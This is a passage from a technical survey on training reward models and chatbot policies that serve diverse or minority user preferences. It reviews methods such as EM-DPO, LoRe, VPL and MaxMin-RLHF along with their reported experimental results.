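Chidambaram and colleagues also propose EM-DPO, an algorithm that combines expectation–maximization with direct preference optimization. It trains one policy $\pi_k$ for each type $k$. Each policy has an implicit score for every response, $\beta\log\frac{\pi_k(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, where $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. These scores give the probability $P_k$ that a person of type $k$ would make a given choice.

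The expectation step uses soft assignment. It calculates the probability that person $i$ belongs to type $k$ as

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\eta_k\prod_j P_k(\text{choice}_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\eta_l\prod_j P_l(\text{choice}_{ij})}$$

The maximization step sets each share $\eta_k$ to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all people. It then trains each policy on everyone's choices, weighting person $i$'s choices by $\gamma_{ik}$. The same procedure works for choices among three responses if $P_k$ is the probability of picking the favorite.

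One experiment started from Mistral 7B and simulated users of three personality types choosing among phrases such as "act wild and crazy". Two of the types, each making up 30% of users, had exactly opposite preferences. Each user made one choice. The table shows each method's accuracy for each type, using the method's best policy for that type.

| Method | Type 1 (30%) | Opposite of type 1 (30%) | Type 3 (40%) |
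|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, true types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

With three-way choices, EM-DPO closed about a quarter of the gap between a single policy and separate policies for the two opposed types, but accuracy for the third type fell by 3 points. Part of the improvement could also come from the extra information in a three-way choice. However, a simpler method that grouped users by the text they had chosen gained less than 2 points from three-way choices, while EM-DPO gained 7 and 3 points for the opposed types. This difference fits the theory, although most of the gap remained.

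The other experiment simulated 1,500 users answering 32 survey questions each, based on real opinion polls in Britain (15% of users), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). Compared with a single policy, EM-DPO raised accuracy for Britain, the smallest group, from 68.1% to 71.0%, but lowered it for Indonesia from 73.2% to 71.5%. Average accuracy across the four countries was 73.0% for the single policy, 73.5% for EM-DPO and 74.0% for policies trained with the countries known. Since even knowing the countries added only one point, this experiment is a weak test of whether the method can help a minority. The paper lists 256 evaluation examples, and if each accuracy comes from that many, its sampling error is almost 3 points.

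EM-DPO increased the score gap between chosen and rejected answers for every country, to a larger gap than policies trained with known countries had. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found real preference types within countries, but the gaps could also have grown because the policies became more confident.

### Combining the policies by regret

A chatbot that knows a user's type can use the matching policy. For cases where it doesn't, Chidambaram and colleagues combine the policies into one by limiting the regret of the worst-off type. The regret of type $k$ is the reward it loses by getting the shared policy $\pi$ instead of its own policy $\pi^*_k$:

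$$R_k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_k}[r_k] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k]$$

The algorithm trains a policy on everyone's choices, measures each type's regret, gives more weight to the types with the most regret, and repeats. It also penalizes the policy for drifting from the starting model.

An advantage of using regret instead of comparing rewards directly is that adding a constant to a type's scores doesn't change its regret. Suppose one type scores responses A and B at 10 and 8, and another scores them at 1 and 3. Maximizing the lower reward means always giving B, because the second type has the lower reward either way. Minimizing the larger regret means giving A and B equally often, because each type loses 2 points when it gets the response it likes less. People of the first type would make the same choices if their scores were 0 and −2, but maximizing the lower reward would then favor A.

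On the survey data, the combined policy's highest regret was 1.73, against 3.18 for a single policy trained in the ordinary way and 3.54 for picking one of EM-DPO's policies at random. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. These regrets are for the types EM-DPO inferred. If it had merged a rare type into a common one, the rare type's losses would not appear in the figures, and the algorithm would not give that type extra weight.

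### When there are too many types

A model with more types than the population has can treat random variation as a difference in preference. Suppose each of 1,000 people has an 80% chance of picking the longer answer in each of five comparisons. By chance, about 58 of them will pick the shorter answer at least three times. With $K=2$ and starting predictions of 0.6 and 0.4, hard assignment first puts those 58 in a separate type. After more iterations, that type has about 260 members and gives the longer answer a probability of only 0.55, although the true probability for its members is 0.8.

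Developers can detect the mistake by collecting new comparisons from the same people. The members of the false type will still pick the longer answer 80% of the time, so their mean log loss is 0.64 under their own reward function and 0.50 under a single function for everyone. A real type should have a lower loss under its own function. Developers can also rerun the algorithm from different starting points and on different halves of the comparisons, since chance groupings are less likely to recur.

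Researchers disagree about whether it is worse to fit too many types or too few. Oliveira-Brochado and Martins cite earlier findings that extra segments cause larger errors in the estimated parameters than missing ones do, and that very small segments can have unstable estimates. In simulations by Dziak and colleagues, models with slightly too many classes often described the population almost as well as the correct model, while models with too few sometimes did much worse. The second result seems more relevant to protecting minorities, because missing a type can make the model predict the opposite of what its members prefer, whereas adding a false type usually makes predictions less accurate for the people assigned to it. Extra types also require more computation. EM-DPO's memory use grows in proportion to $K$, and its training time grows at least as fast.

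Chidambaram and colleagues chose the number of types, $K$, using a separate validation set with extensive data on a few diverse users. The average score gap peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that, so they used four in both experiments, although the personality data had only three. Accuracy showed no clear trend. Their measure is poor at detecting false types. It evaluates each group with the policy that suits that group best, so an unnecessary extra policy is unlikely to lower the result.

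A validation set can also miss a rare type. If a type makes up 5% of the population, a random sample of 40 people has a 13% chance of including none. Even if the sample includes two, they count for only a twentieth of the average score, so a large improvement in predictions for them could look like noise. Developers looking for small types need to check whether a higher $K$ greatly improves predictions for a few people, as well as whether it improves the average.

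## Shared representations, low-rank rewards and training for the worst-served group

Latent-class models usually give each type its own reward function, and a small type may not supply enough comparisons to train one. Suppose a reward model has 4,096 frozen features, and developers have 10,000 comparisons, 500 of them from a 5% minority. A separate model for the minority then has to fit 4,096 weights from 500 comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses an error bound for such models that is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's number of comparisons, so the bound is about 4.5 times as large with 500 comparisons as with 10,000.

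A single model trained on everyone's preferences has plenty of data but tends to learn those of the majority. Several designs try to avoid this trade-off by sharing most of the model across people and letting only a small part vary.

### Building each person's reward from shared parts

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn $K$ reward functions that everyone shares. Person $i$'s reward is a weighted average of them:

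$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,R_k(x,y), \qquad w_{ik}\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k} w_{ik}=1$$

Training fits the shared functions and everyone's weights together. Adding a new person then requires fitting only their $K$ weights, with the functions held fixed. If each function is a linear score on 4,096 features and $K=5$, the model has 20,480 shared parameters plus five for each person.

The loss averages over each person's comparisons before it averages over people, so someone who supplied ten comparisons counts as much as someone who supplied 200. But a taste few people hold still has little influence on which functions the model learns, as with the ten users who cared about humor in the earlier low-rank example.

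### Tastes outside the span

No choice of weights can represent a taste outside the span of the shared functions, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Suppose the functions measure detail and formality, and a new user cares only about humor, which varies independently of both. If the weights can take any value, fitting sets both close to zero, and the model predicts about 50/50 on every pair. LoRe's weights must add up to one, so the best fit weights each function by one half. When one response is a unit higher on both detail and formality, the model gives a 73% chance that this user will pick it, although the user cares about neither. More comparisons from the user won't help, because training no longer changes the shared functions.

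Most people's true directions in the feature space will lie only partly in the span. Let $\theta$ be the angle between a person's true direction and the nearest direction in the span. If the differences between paired responses are equally likely to point in any direction, a model that uses this nearest direction orders a fraction $1-\theta/\pi$ of the pairs as the person's own score would. For example, if someone weights detail by 0.6 and humor by 0.8 but the model has only detail, $\theta$ is 53° and the model agrees with that person on about 70% of pairs.

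Because LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, it also can't use a shared function to represent people who dislike what that function rewards. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 people, some of whom liked what others disliked. With one shared function, LoRe ordered 51% of held-out pairs correctly, while a version that allowed negative weights reached 89%. LoRe also reached 89% with two functions, since the second can be the reverse of the first.

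*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* allows negative weights and represents each new person by the closest reward function in the span of the shared functions. In its simulation of people from three centuries, the fitted rewards ranked 86% to 91% of pairs in the same order as the true rewards. However, the simulated people's rewards came from the same six moral dimensions as the shared functions, so nobody's preferences could lie outside the span.

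Recommender systems have a similar problem when they fill in missing ratings with the simplest pattern that fits the known ones. According to *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), this pattern may give a rating of zero to everything a minority likes. The paper studies whether majority users could prevent this by deliberately engaging with the minority's items.

### A retest of LoRe on real preferences

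Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe ordered 71% of comparisons correctly for new PRISM users who had each supplied about four comparisons, against 61% for a single reward model. Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's results. They report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that a bug in the released preprocessing code affected the published figures. The ten-point gain is therefore not good evidence that the method works.

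Eldagla and colleagues then compared LoRe with their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), on corrected data from 200 people in Community Alignment. Both methods used frozen features from a released Skywork reward model, which on its own ordered 64% of the held-out pairs correctly.

| Method | Accuracy on training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 99.5% | 61% |
| RBD | 72.5% | 67% |

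RBD represents each person's weights as $\bar w + \delta_i$, a shared part plus a personal deviation, and penalizes the size of both. Eldagla and colleagues attribute RBD's advantage to regularization rather than capacity. LoRe nearly matched the original Skywork model with one shared function but fell behind as they added more, because the extra capacity went into memorizing the training pairs.

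Setting all the personal deviations to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. This held without any penalty on the deviations, and for people who had supplied at least 200 comparisons. For new people, fitting a deviation to five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. The deviations also brought no reliable gain on PRISM.

RBD detected personal tastes when the researchers planted them. In the simulation with 60 people, a single direction ordered 52% of pairs correctly, while each person's own direction ordered 91% correctly. Adding an artificial preference to the PRISM data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The explanation may be that real differences in taste are weaker than the planted ones, or that the features don't encode them. The features come from a model trained to predict one score for everyone, so it may have discarded information that only matters for some people. An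 average over 200 people could also hide a large gain for two or three of them.

### Inferring a user vector from past choices

Another way to share a model is to give it a description of the user as an extra input. In variational preference learning (VPL), Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train two networks together. An encoder reads a few of a person's past choices and outputs a probability distribution $q$ over a vector $z$. The reward model then scores a response given both the prompt and a vector drawn from that distribution. Training maximizes

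$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice}\mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid \text{past choices})\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution that is the same for everyone.

The table shows accuracy on simulated users. In the first test, two users agreed on the best and worst of four kinds of pet but not on the order of the middle two. In the other tests, users judged responses by different standards, such as helpfulness or honesty, and the researchers removed pairs on which all users agreed. The third column shows results for a model that predicts a spread of scores.

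| Test and base model | Single score | Spread of scores | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs (GPT-2) | 63% | 71% | 100% |
| Two standards (GPT-2) | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Two standards (Llama 2 7B) | 47% | 50% | 76% |
| Four standards (GPT-2) | 53% | 53% | 61% |

The second and third rows come close to separating the effect of model capacity from the effect of information about the user. Replacing GPT-2 with the much larger Llama 2 did not improve the single-score model, while providing a few of the user's past choices raised accuracy by 25 points or more at either size. We would expect this if two equally common types of user disagree on every pair. The researchers trained the Llama models only once, and the simulated users were far more consistent than real people.

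VPL needs past choices from each user, but here it used only two to eight. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues halved the number of questions by asking the most informative ones.

The KL term is a form of regularization that can make the vector ignore a small group. In the length example without the phrase "Quick question", each group follows its own preference 80% of the time. With a 10% minority, knowing a person's group lowers the mean log loss by 0.073 per prediction. A vector that reveals the group with certainty adds at least 0.33 to the KL term, averaged over people. With the KL term at full strength, revealing the group can therefore lower the total loss only if one vector is used for at least five predictions. The minimum is four predictions for two equal groups and seven for a 1% minority.

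In the extreme case, known as posterior collapse, the encoder outputs nearly the same distribution for everyone, and the reward model becomes an ordinary single-score one. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports this collapse in VPL. The paper studies it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a person's history, which creates a fictitious user with opposite tastes. When the encoder works, the swap flips the center of its distribution to the opposite side and leaves the spread unchanged. The paper's proposed remedy builds on this pattern.

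### Rare tastes in personalized models

Even a model that receives information about the user can serve people with common tastes better than people with uncommon ones. *PAFO* measured this on two benchmarks, Personal-LLM and DSP. The table includes P-RLHF, another personalized method, and reweighting of minority examples.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
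|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL did slightly worse than ordinary training for both groups. On DSP, both methods were wrong about the minority's choices more than two thirds of the time, so they had reversed its preferences. P-RLHF raised the minority's accuracy by 38 points with almost no loss of accuracy for the majority. A model that couldn't distinguish the groups could not have done this on pairs where the groups disagree, so how a personalized model is designed and trained can matter more than whether it is personalized.

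Developers often fear losing accuracy for the majority. Compared with ordinary training, reweighting lowered it by 2.4 points on DSP but raised it on Personal-LLM.

PAFO is meant to avoid that drawback by using its specialized group models to train a single "student" model for everyone. The student learns from the recorded choices and from the probabilities that each person's group model predicts. Its input includes a learned vector for the user and some of the user's past choices, but not the group label, so developers need group labels only during training. Accuracy for the majority rose by 3 points on one benchmark and stayed the same on the other.

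### Predicting a spread of scores

When developers know nothing about who is judging, a reward model can still reveal that people disagree. Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for hidden context, predicts a range of scores for each response. One version outputs a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

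$$P(a\succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_a-r_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Poddar and colleagues point out that such a model can't predict a particular user's reward. It may not even show whether the minority likes or dislikes a response. If 80% of people score a response at 1 and 20% at −1, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.8. If 80% score it at 0.2 and 20% at 2.2, the mean and standard deviation are the same, but the minority loves the response instead of hating it.

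Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, that pairwise comparisons can't determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. A one-point gap between the means with standard deviations of 1 gives a 76% preference, and so does a two-point gap with standard deviations of 2. This ambiguity alone wouldn't stop a model from finding the most contested responses, because doubling doesn't change which ones have the widest spread. But the researchers also found that the predicted means and spreads stayed strongly correlated in practice, which suggests that the model was not separating quality from disagreement.

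Their solution adds two labels to each response, called anchors, which record whether its score passes a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. If shares $q_1$ and $q_2$ of people put the response above each threshold, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that 90% of people find acceptable and 30% find excellent has a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1. One that 70% find acceptable and 50% find excellent has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 3.8, so it is better on average but much more divisive.

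In the experiments, the anchor labels came from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges, not from people. Each response got one automatic label, which can't show how people would split. The resulting spread may reflect how predictable the judge is more than how much people disagree.

The anchors did improve general accuracy, though not on every test. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, they raised the RewardBench score from 72% to between 78% and 82%. Accuracy on PPE-P, a test based on human preferences, fell from 59% to between 56% and 58%, but it rose by up to 2 points with two other training datasets. Since the anchors bring in knowledge from stronger models, the gains don't necessarily come from representing disagreement better.

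Developers who predict a spread of scores must also decide how to treat contested responses. Fang and colleagues got better results, as measured by another reward model, when they chose responses using a low quantile of the predicted scores instead of the mean. This avoids responses that some people may hate, but it also penalizes responses that a few people love. In the earlier example with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.8, the predicted tenth percentile is −0.43 for both populations, although nobody in the second one scores the response below 0.2.

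### Training for the lowest group reward

If each group has its own reward function, developers still have to combine them to train one chatbot. In MaxMin-RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues maximize the reward of the worst-served group:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_u\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The algorithm first learns the groups' reward functions by expectation–maximization. At each step of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise that group's reward.

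The groups' sizes don't enter this objective. Suppose an 80% majority scores long, short and medium answers at 1, 0 and 0.7, while the minority scores them at 0, 1 and 0.7. Maximizing the average reward means always giving long answers, while maximizing the lowest reward means always giving medium ones. Switching from long to medium answers lowers the majority's reward by 0.3 and raises the minority's by 0.7. Without medium answers, maximizing the lowest reward would mean giving long and short answers equally often, and the average reward would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. The outcome also depends on the zero point of each group's scores, a weakness that led Chidambaram and colleagues to use regret instead.

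Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method with pairs of user groups simulated by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's standard, preferred each trained chatbot to the original Tulu2-7B. Group B is the minority in the 10:1 split.

| Dataset and group | MaxMin | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
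| P2, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The largest difference is on P1, where the minority's win rate is 60.0% with MaxMin and 45.1% with a single reward trained at 10:1. But the MaxMin figures appear to come from evenly split users, so a single reward trained at 1:1 is the fairer comparison. Against that, the difference on P1 falls from 15 points to 8, and the differences on the other datasets are only 2 or 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, some of the remaining difference could be chance. The majority, group A, also did slightly better under MaxMin on all three datasets.

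### When the worst-served group is also small

MaxMin gives a small group full influence over the policy, but the group's reward function is still learned from little data. Mukherjee and colleagues tested what happens when the group's share shrinks, using two simulated tasks and assuming the groups are known. In one task, the majority wanted concise film reviews, while the minority cared mostly about positive sentiment and a little about concision. In the other, both groups wanted correct answers to math problems, but the majority wanted short answers and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations.

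The paper's own method, SharedRep-RLHF, keeps the same objective but builds the groups' reward functions from shared parts, much as LoRe does for individuals. The table shows the minority's average score for the trained chatbot's responses.

| Minority's share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
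| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| MaxMin with true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

On reviews, MaxMin's score for the minority fell by 12% as the group's share dropped from 20% to 1%, while SharedRep's fell by 5%. Both groups valued concision, so the majority's data helped the model learn part of what the minority wanted. The last row uses the true reward functions, so the gap between it and another row measures how much the chatbot loses because the learned reward functions are inaccurate. At a 1% share, SharedRep recovered 44% of that loss.

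The results on math are less regular. SharedRep was well ahead when the minority's share was 10% or less, but MaxMin was ahead at 15% and 20%. One plausible reason is that a larger minority has enough data to fit a separate reward function, and sharing parts fitted mostly to the majority makes that fit worse. MaxMin also did worse at 5% than at 1%, which a shortage of data can't explain, so part of the pattern may reflect differences between training runs.

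Mukherjee and colleagues state a theorem in which each group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset rather than the size of the group's own data. This can't be true in general, because a group with no comparisons would have no data from which to learn its own weights. Sharing does reduce the number of weights that must be learned from each group's data. In the review task, there were two shared parts with weights that add up to one, so only one number had to be learned separately for each group.

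### Choosing the groups

Some methods find the groups automatically, so their results depend on how well they do it. Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), the clustering method from the simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues, uses a separate reward model for each cluster of raters. It groups raters by the average content and length of the responses they chose. It doesn't maximize the lowest reward or share trained parameters between the reward models.

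Overall accuracy rose from 46.9% with a single reward model to 67.9%, and the gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 points. The group that had been best served became the worst served, although its accuracy also rose. Gopinadh and colleagues call this group the majority, but all three groups had 20 raters, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to a small group. The test set had about 15 raters and 240 comparisons, or roughly 80 per group, so a gap of 9.6 points could easily arise by chance. The clusters matched the true groups only moderately, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

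With a max-min objective, drawing the groups differently can change the outcome for everyone. In the example of long, short and medium answers, the 20% minority might include 1% of the population who want only short answers and score medium ones at 0. If developers leave these people in the minority, the minority's average score for medium answers is 0.67, and the policy gives medium answers about 97% of the time. If developers make the 1% a separate group, the policy gives long and short answers equally often and no medium ones. The 1%'s average reward then rises from 0.03 to 0.5, while everyone else's falls from about 0.7 to 0.5.
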